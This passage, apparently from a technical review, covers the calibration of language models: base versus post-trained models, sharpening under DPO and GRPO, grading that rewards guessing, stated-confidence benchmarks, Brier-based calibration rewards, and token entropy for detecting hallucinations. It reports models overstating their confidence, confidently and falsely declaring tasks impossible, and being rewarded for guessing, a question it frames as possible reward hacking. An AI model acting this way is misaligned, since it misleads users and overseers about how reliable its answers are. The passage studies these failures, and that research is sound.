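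From these three steps, one would expect a base model to be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. This condition doesn't require the model to identify the correct answer, so one can check it without an answer key.

The prediction covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not be surprised to see miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The mechanism gives no reason to expect a model to have low confidence in a misconception it has learned.

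### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Each prompt included five worked examples in that style.

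For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1. They used simple text matching to extract the final answer from most of the mathematics responses, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, to extract and group the answers from the rest. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, using a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 instead of the automatic one.

Nearly all base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence, which fits the idea that it depends on meaning rather than phrasing. Calibration error also showed no relation to accuracy. Weaker base models gave more wrong answers than stronger ones, but their samples disagreed correspondingly more.

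Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. The theory doesn't require this. It predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy loss and makes no prediction for the rest. Comparing a base model with its released assistant version also mixes several training stages, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked more closely at three models from one lineage:

- Mistral-7B, a base model
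- a version after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, again with cross-entropy loss
- a version after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses where one is marked as better

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because each version builds on the one before, but it covers only one series of 7-billion-parameter models.

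They also tested the condition itself, that a model can predict its own answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The adapted model had to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the distribution of final answers that the original model gave over 50 samples. The remaining error measures how hard that distribution is to learn. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three response styles, models whose answer distribution was easy to learn were also well calibrated.

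The result supports the theory, but less strongly than a correlation over 15 points might suggest. The points with large errors on both measures were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between runs with and without chain-of-thought, and some other effect of reasoning could produce the same pattern.

### Why base models that reason are underconfident

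The base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. They were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause.

The explanation is that confidence is defined as the share of samples that give the most common answer. Suppose each chain of reasoning has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer to a problem, and the failed chains end in many different wrong answers. With 50 samples, the right answer will almost always be the most common one. If this is true of every problem, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time, but its confidence is only about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues report this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often led by only a small margin.

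Here too, a positive $\tau$ would lower the loss by shifting probability towards the top answer. But to apply it, the model would have to predict at the first token of its reasoning which final answer the reasoning is likely to reach. It usually can't, since the point of writing out the steps is to compute something that the model couldn't produce immediately. The reduction in loss is therefore no longer easy to achieve, and pretraining doesn't achieve it.

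This underconfidence applies to the answer chosen by vote. A user who takes a single response to one of these problems gets the right answer 60% of the time, so the correct capability confidence, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is 0.6. The same spread of answers, and so the same entropy, can therefore correspond to different chances that the top answer is right. When a calibrated base model answers directly, a top answer with a share of 0.6 has a 60% chance of being right. After reasoning, a top answer with the same share can be almost certain to be right. A map from entropy to confidence fitted on direct answers would fail on reasoned ones.

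Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. Errors scattered across many different answers can't produce overconfidence in the top answer, so on the harder problems the models must often have repeated the same wrong answer.

### Does supervised tuning damage calibration?

The Mistral comparison points to preference tuning as the cause of worse calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, which followed calibration through every stage of training. They found that calibration in pretraining improved with model size and mostly with training time. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and measured the probabilities of single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice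 option or the first token of a name in a Wikipedia text.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more training made it worse still. Calibration declined most with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model. It declined less with conversations written by volunteers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of those conversations. Training with LoRA also reduced the decline. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model caused no significant further decline.

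This is only weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which limited the damage in their own experiments, and they started from a model whose calibration had already worsened.

Their finding on instruction tuning has held up better. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on each of two instruction datasets and tested them on two multilingual multiple-choice benchmarks. ECE rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the worst case, Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU rose from 0.051 to 0.317, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B on the other benchmark, where its ECE fell slightly and its accuracy improved.

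Two studies find that supervised tuning harms calibration, while the newer theory gives a reason why it should not. They may disagree because they measure confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of tokens or listed options, while Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of sampled responses with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of studies that define confidence differently. This difference may also explain why they found no benefit from model size when earlier work on multiple-choice questions did.

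A second and probably more important explanation is that cross-entropy loss encourages calibration only on the kind of text used in training. Instruction datasets are small and consist largely of chat, whereas the tests were multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues' tests also covered dozens of languages that were mostly missing from the tuning data. Repeated passes over a small dataset can also cause overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on new text. An overfitted model is no longer loss-optimal on new questions, so the theory doesn't predict that it will be calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers tend to keep training them after the test loss has started to rise.

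Huang and colleagues' remedy, label smoothing, fits this interpretation. It mixes each training target with a uniform distribution, so a predicted probability of 1 never minimizes the training loss. With 10% smoothing, Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU fell from 0.317 to 0.044, while its accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

The Mistral comparison covers only one supervised model, which was better calibrated than its DPO successor, so it doesn't show that supervised tuning generally preserves calibration. Measuring both kinds of confidence on the same models, before and after tuning, would settle more of the disagreement than further studies that measure only one.

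### How reward training sharpens the distribution

Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right for 60% of these questions and B for the other 40%, but the model can't tell which questions are which. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always answering A gets 0.6. The reward therefore favours giving A a probability of 1.

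The reward training raised accuracy but removed entropy as a warning of errors. Before the training, two samples disagreed 48% of the time and the entropy was 0.673 nats. Afterwards the entropy was zero, but the model was still wrong on 40% of the questions, and errors that used to change with the seed now occurred at low entropy.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a similar argument and calls the effect distribution sharpening. Common reinforcement learning methods limit how much one update can change a model, but many updates in the same direction can still make a slightly favored output almost certain.

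DPO can also make a model overconfident, but in a different way, by turning a mild preference among raters into a confident answer. Its loss depends only on how much training raises the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when those odds have grown by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is 58, enough to take A from even odds to a probability of 0.983. This calculation assumes that there are only two possible responses and that training reaches the optimum.

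Xie and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen3-4B, which had gone through reinforcement learning before its release. They trained it further in three ways on the same data, covering seven tasks. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

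| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but their results are mixed. ECE fell under both methods, and AUROC fell only under DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for any overconfident model. This is plausible for GRPO, because accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.028. The experiment can't show how much damage the original reinforcement learning did, because there was no version of the model from before that training to compare against.

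The large improvement from supervised tuning was measured on the same seven tasks that the training data covered. These included the question about whether an answer was correct, so the model had learned the judgement that the tests measured. The result agrees with the theory, which predicts calibration on questions like those in training. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who tested on questions unlike the tuning data.

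Sharpening is clearer in the distribution of the released model's confidence, which was close to 0 or 1 for most questions. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents before answering a trivia question if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence values lay in between. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. The sharpened confidence still ranked answers fairly well, but changing the threshold gave an operator little control over how cautious the system was.

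Supervised tuning can also sharpen a distribution. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, average entropy over the answer options fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For Gemma2-2B on GlobalMMLU, it fell from 1.787 to 0.949 while ECE rose to 0.317. (These values must be in bits, because entropy over four options can't exceed 1.386 nats.) Label smoothing brought the entropy back up to 1.673. Low entropy after tuning therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the answers.

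### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration makes some errors unavoidable in a base model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, it is perfectly calibrated even though it is almost always wrong, because its confidence and its accuracy are both about 0.003.

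Their proof treats any language model as a classifier of true and false statements, which counts a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, this classifier will make mistakes, and the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

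The bound assumes a weak form of calibration, in which the statements above the threshold have about the same total probability under the model as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that if the two totals differed, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues later generalised this kind of argument. A model without this calibration can avoid the bound, for instance by answering "I don't know" to everything.

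Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" only when needed, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever $p > 0$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

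If a wrong answer instead lost $c$ points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the probability $p$ of being correct is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence alongside those benchmarks. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, repeats the case against accuracy-based grading.

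The incentive argument explains why models guess when they could abstain. Guessing does not by itself make a model overconfident, because a model that never abstains can still give each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. But grading on accuracy also discourages this. In the example with A and B, always giving the likelier answer scores 0.6, while varying the answer in this way scores 0.52. Training towards such grades would therefore remove both the abstentions and the disagreement between samples that could have warned of errors in their place.

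It is unknown how much of the observed behaviour this explains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that that paper's analysis names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. The 2026 study is designed to isolate the incentive by comparing questions about obscure but real material with unanswerable ones. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is nearly the same for both, but the honest response differs.

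*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument altogether. It claims that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining but only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but not whether it produces any. By contrast, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper of the same name, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain.

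The objection is correct about the mechanism, but it doesn't refute the incentive argument, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens that training can make more or less probable. It is a stronger objection to the hope that better grading would be enough, because rewarding abstention helps only if something inside the model differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Otherwise the model will learn to abstain at the wrong times.

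## How well models state their own confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence value from a language model is to ask for one. This method, called verbalized confidence, requires neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling, so it works with any model that accepts a prompt. In a typical example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompts models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

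The model generates its stated confidence by sampling tokens, like the rest of its text. Suppose that, after giving its answer, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the token "90", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "50". The user sees only one of these numbers, and another seed may produce a different one. These probabilities don't measure how likely the answer is to be right, and nothing in the process makes the stated number match the probability the model gave to the answer. For example, a model could choose "G12C" over "G12D" with a probability of 0.55 and then write that it is 95% sure.

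P(True) measures the token probability of "true" when a model is asked whether its answer is correct. A confidence number that the model writes out depends instead on the prompt and on what the model has learned to write in such contexts. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) first asked for any number from 0 to 1, but switched to a five-level scale because the models used only a few values, such as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95.

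### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

The main alternative for a user without token probabilities is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They tested 12 open-weight models from the gpt-oss, Llama, Qwen3, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families on seven datasets, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They drew ten responses to each prompt, 685,000 in total, and applied every method to the same responses. The average response had 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set and 2,403 on GPQA.

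On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. Confidence by agreement was the share of the ten responses that reached the same judgement. On arithmetic questions, it was the share that reached the same final number.

Agreement was the best calibrated of the four methods tested. Stated confidence did not correlate with accuracy in the instruction-tuned models, which used a small set of mostly high numbers. Stated confidence was slightly better in the reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. The fourth method multiplied together the confidence values for each token, which gives a result near zero for any long response. For example, 500 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.007.

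Part of the advantage of agreement comes from the design of the multiple-choice test. If ten judgements of an option split eight to two, the eight get a confidence of 0.8 and the two get 0.2, and whenever the eight are right, the two are wrong. Accuracy therefore rises with agreement as long as majorities are usually right. If majorities of every size were right 75% of the time, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the ten agreement levels, a measure that Müller and colleagues use to compare the methods, would still be about 0.90. Their calibration plots are better evidence because they show whether accuracy matches each level of agreement. The arithmetic questions don't have this symmetry between majority and minority judgements.

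Müller and colleagues warn against relying on ECE alone, because it mostly reflects accuracy when a model's confidence values are nearly all the same. They therefore show calibration plots alongside every ECE.

They also argue that no later correction can recover the information lost when confidence values collapse in this way. This is true if the values are identical, but values crowded near 0 and 1 can still be used to rank answers. The released Qwen3-4B that Xie and colleagues tested had such values and reached an AUROC of 0.806.

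Measuring agreement takes ten responses instead of one, and it gives high confidence to any mistake that the model repeats. Müller and colleagues found no sign that repeated mistakes were a systematic problem in their tests, but in the Sem-ECE tests on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement was far higher than its accuracy. Agreement's good calibration on science and arithmetic questions therefore doesn't extend to every kind of question or every model.

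### Recent commercial models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found much better stated confidence in some commercial models. Their benchmark has 200 private questions in four equal groups:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one slip produces a plausible wrong option
- exact words from well-known books
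- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Fifteen models answered every question three times at temperature 1. One volunteer also answered all 200 questions, with internet access and one minute per question. When a model refused to answer, usually because of copyright concerns on questions about books, the refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence.

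The table shows some of the paper's results. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the Brier score each respondent would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. This score is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
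| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had lower Brier scores than the human tester, but only by 0.002, which is less than the models' variation between runs. They also got more answers right. Compared with stating a constant confidence, the tester's stated confidence lowered the Brier score by 0.103, Claude's by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. By this measure, the tester was better than either model at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison includes only one person, and the tester's reported accuracies in the four groups average 66%, not the 70.5% used here, so one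 of those figures must be wrong. Using 66% would make the tester's advantage larger.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. That score is hard to beat for models that know some of the answers, because Brier scores are hardest to keep low when accuracy is near 50%. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191, which is better than the 0.220 it would get by always stating its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse on both comparisons. Nearly all its stated values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they were barely related to whether its answers were right.

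Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences between models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points, but the Brier score fell from 0.149 to 0.103 and ECE fell by half. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but high effort gave no further gain (0.121). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer release isn't necessarily better calibrated.

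A respondent can also do fairly well in this benchmark by recognising the type of question. The tester got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone equally accurate who always stated their accuracy for that type of question as their confidence would score 0.157, compared with 0.224 for always stating the overall average of 66% (lower is better). Real users' questions rarely fall into groups that differ so obviously in difficulty. The better models recognised the unknowable questions and stated about 25% confidence, but they guessed right far more often than that, which suggests that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

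### Harder tests

Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed a run of steps, about 12 on average, from each of 200 formal proofs and asked 24 models to fill them in. A program checked each completion, so the grading didn't depend on another model's judgement. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The models' expected calibration error (ECE) therefore depends partly on this conversion.

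GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.12, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.13. Every other model was above 0.2, nearly always because of overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-0528 were above 0.4. For Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B and a Mistral reasoning model, stated confidence was usually 70 to 90 percentage points too high.

Differences in accuracy could explain much of this ranking, but not all of it. Grok-3 completed only 1% of the proofs, so any confidence it expressed was almost certain to be excessive. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had nearly the same accuracy (61% and 62%), with ECEs of 0.12 and 0.27. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, which was assigned a value of 95%, it was right almost exactly that often.

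The best models were much less well calibrated at some other confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error reached 0.75 at one level. Its ECE was only 0.12, so that level contained at most about 16% of its answers, and the 0.75 estimate may rest on very few answers.

Low confidence would have been especially useful when a model gave up on a gap. Only seven of the 200 were impossible to fill, but DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible, with a median confidence of 4 out of 5. Although these answers resemble abstentions, they are confident false claims. The models' explanations often cited the problem's complexity, which is a reason for doubt but does not show that no solution exists.

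*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) reported that overconfidence remained common. All eight models it covers were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 and an average confidence 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy. The largest such gap was 59.6 points.

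Answers with higher stated confidence were still generally right more often, so the study uses the confidence numbers only to sort answers into groups. People then check a sample from each group, and the results give an estimate of the model's overall accuracy. This works even if answers stated with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, because the checks measure each group's accuracy.

### Rewarding an honest number

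Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. A reward for correctness alone ignores the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a Brier-score term, as Finlay and colleagues describe it. With $c$ for correctness and $p$ for the stated confidence, one can write the combined reward as

$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $\mu$ of being right, the expected reward is

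$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mu^2 - (p - \mu)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $p = \mu$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The first term grows with $\mu$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and stating 1 scores 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. The model could then get the best possible score by always giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With the correctness reward added, the first answer scores 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one still scores 0.

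A penalty equal to the absolute difference $|p - c|$ would encourage exaggeration. At a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. The logarithmic score is $\ln p$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one.

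The logarithmic score can still favor deliberately wrong answers when it is added to correctness with equal weight. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.311 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would score 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty for uncertainty never outweighs the expected reward for being right.

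### Asking before and after reasoning

CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, has the model state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. During training, the model produces several responses to each problem. The reward uses Brier terms to compare the first confidence with the share of those responses that are correct, and the second with whether the individual response is correct. It also includes terms for correctness and for following the required format.

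For the first number, using the group's success rate as the target mainly reduces noise. Training towards single outcomes would have the same optimum, because the success rate is the best forecast of a single outcome before reasoning. For the second number, the choice of target changes what the model learns. On the Sotorasib question, the group target would be 0.5 for both answers, so training towards it would penalise the model for stating lower confidence in G12D, the wrong answer.

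Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results for the confidence stated after each answer to 1,000 similar problems.

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Correctness reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
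| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

With only the correctness reward, the larger model got 83.3% of the answers right and had an ECE of 0.162, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Its AUROC was close to chance. Adding a scoring rule fixed most of this, and CALIBER then improved the smaller model a lot more but the larger one only slightly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

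Another 30B model in the comparison, trained to state its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's. Its AUROC was only 0.508, so it had apparently learned to state nearly the same confidence for every problem.

To test whether matching each number to its own target mattered, Finlay and colleagues trained models with the two targets swapped. On the mathematics problems, the swap raised the 30B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered the 7B model's. On three other datasets, it raised ECE for both models. The 30B model's ECE on GPQA, for example, rose from 0.025 to 0.143. AUROC changed much less, perhaps because it depends mostly on telling easy questions from hard ones, which both targets reward.

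CALIBER was difficult to train with all the rewards at once. The first confidence soon settled on a few values and stayed there, because its reward varied little between responses to the same problem and the other rewards dominated. Finlay and colleagues had to train this confidence alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B model and 100 in the 30B model.

Reasoning also changed the model's confidence only modestly. On the three other datasets, the 7B model's confidence after reasoning was an average of 4.97 percentage points higher than before when its answer was right, and 3.61 points lower when it was wrong.

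Training on mathematics improved calibration much less on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, where the 30B model answered only about 5% of questions correctly, CALIBER reduced its ECE from 0.887 to 0.399, but the model still stated an average confidence of about 45%.

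## Token entropy from a single answer

Token entropy, unlike a stated confidence, comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes an answer. Anyone with access to these probabilities can score the answer without a second prompt or further samples.

Let $p_v^{(t)}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$, and let $V$ be its vocabulary. The token entropy at that step is

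$$h^{(t)} = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v^{(t)} \ln p_v^{(t)}$$

Token entropy depends on the whole probability distribution over the next token, not on which token the software draws. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can be at most about 11.5 nats.

Companies that reveal token probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) estimates each token's entropy from these probabilities and averages the estimates over the answer. An interface can also show each estimate as its token appears.

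### Reducing an answer to one number

An answer of $m$ tokens has $m$ entropies, which must be combined into a single score to serve as a warning. The most common choice is their mean. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) calls this length-normalised entropy because the total is divided by the number of tokens.

*TRACE* (2026) lists similar scores based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, including the lowest probability, the first token's probability and the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of all the probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.711, while the plain product is 0.36. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, which is 1.41 here.

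These scores can give conflicting results for the same answer. Suppose a model answers the Sotorasib question in eight tokens. Seven have an entropy of 0.02 nats, and the one where it chooses between C and D has 0.693. In a wordier answer, the model makes the same choice, but with 39 nearly certain tokens around it.

| Entropy (nats) | 8 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.833 | 1.473 |
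| Mean | 0.104 | 0.037 |
| Maximum | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| First token | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The extra words raise the total entropy and lower the mean, although the model's uncertainty about the drug's target is unchanged. The maximum stays the same here, but it tends to grow with length because each additional token is another chance for a harmless spike. If 2% of harmless tokens exceed some threshold, an answer with 10 of them has an 18% chance of a false alarm, and one with 100 has an 87% chance.

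*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes a baseline that takes the maximum over a single entity, such as a name. This avoids both problems, but it requires a separate way to identify where the entity begins and ends.

A score can also use how entropy is spread across the tokens. Eight tokens at 0.104 nats each have the same mean entropy as the short answer in the table, but none of them reflects a real choice between two options.

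### Uncertainty about wording

Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but starts half of its answers with "Paris" and half with "It's Paris". Its first-token entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as for an even split between G12C and G12D, although every answer is right. Conversely, if the model always starts with "It's", the first-token entropy is zero even when the next word could be either Paris or Lyon.

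Each string has only one meaning, so the entropy over whole answers splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{string}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{string} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The last term is the average entropy over different wordings of the same meaning. If the model answers Paris with probability 0.9 and Lyon with probability 0.1, the entropy over meanings is 0.325 nats. If it also puts "It's" before the answer half the time, whichever city it names, the wording adds another 0.693 nats. More than two-thirds of the 1.018-nat total then comes from wording rather than uncertainty about the city.

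Token entropies contain the same mixture. The first token is "It" with probability 0.5, "Paris" with 0.45 or "Lyon" with 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.856 nats. After "It's", the choice of city adds 0.325 nats. The answer "Paris" therefore has a total token entropy of 0.856 nats and "It's Paris" has 1.181, although they make the same claim. The average total over all the answers the model could give is again 1.018 nats.

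Semantic entropy removes the wording term, but it needs several sampled answers. With a single answer, one can only limit the variation in wording, for example by asking the model to use as few words as possible.

### The first token of an error

A token's position affects its entropy because each token narrows down what can follow. Suppose a model has not learned who wrote a book and wrongly answers "Ernest Hemingway". Entropy may be high at the first name, but once the model has generated "Ernest", "Hemingway" is almost certain to come next, so the surname's entropy is close to zero even though it is also wrong.

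In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured this effect on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to questions, summarisation requests and data-to-text tasks. Annotators had marked the passages that contradicted the supplied source or had no basis in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the token distributions for responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These responses contained 6,857 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens depending on the model.

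They then tested how well various scores separated hallucinated tokens from all other tokens. For the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC of almost 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every score's AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Within individual responses the average pattern was similar, but results for the first token varied widely from one response to another.

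A per-token AUROC of 0.8 can still produce many false alarms, because most tokens are correct. If the entropies of correct tokens and first hallucinated tokens followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that caught about 70% of first hallucinated tokens would also flag 25% of correct ones. In a response with 200 correct tokens and one error, it would raise 50 false alarms.

Snel and Oh call the later tokens "conditional" because the model generates them after the start of the error. They assume this explains the drop in entropy but don't test it. Their comparison also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the first token of any name, number or phrase has high entropy, whether or not it is correct. This is because most of the correct tokens in the comparison come from the middle of a phrase. Snel and Oh also compare hallucinated spans with the opening tokens of correct responses,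 but these usually don't begin names or numbers either.

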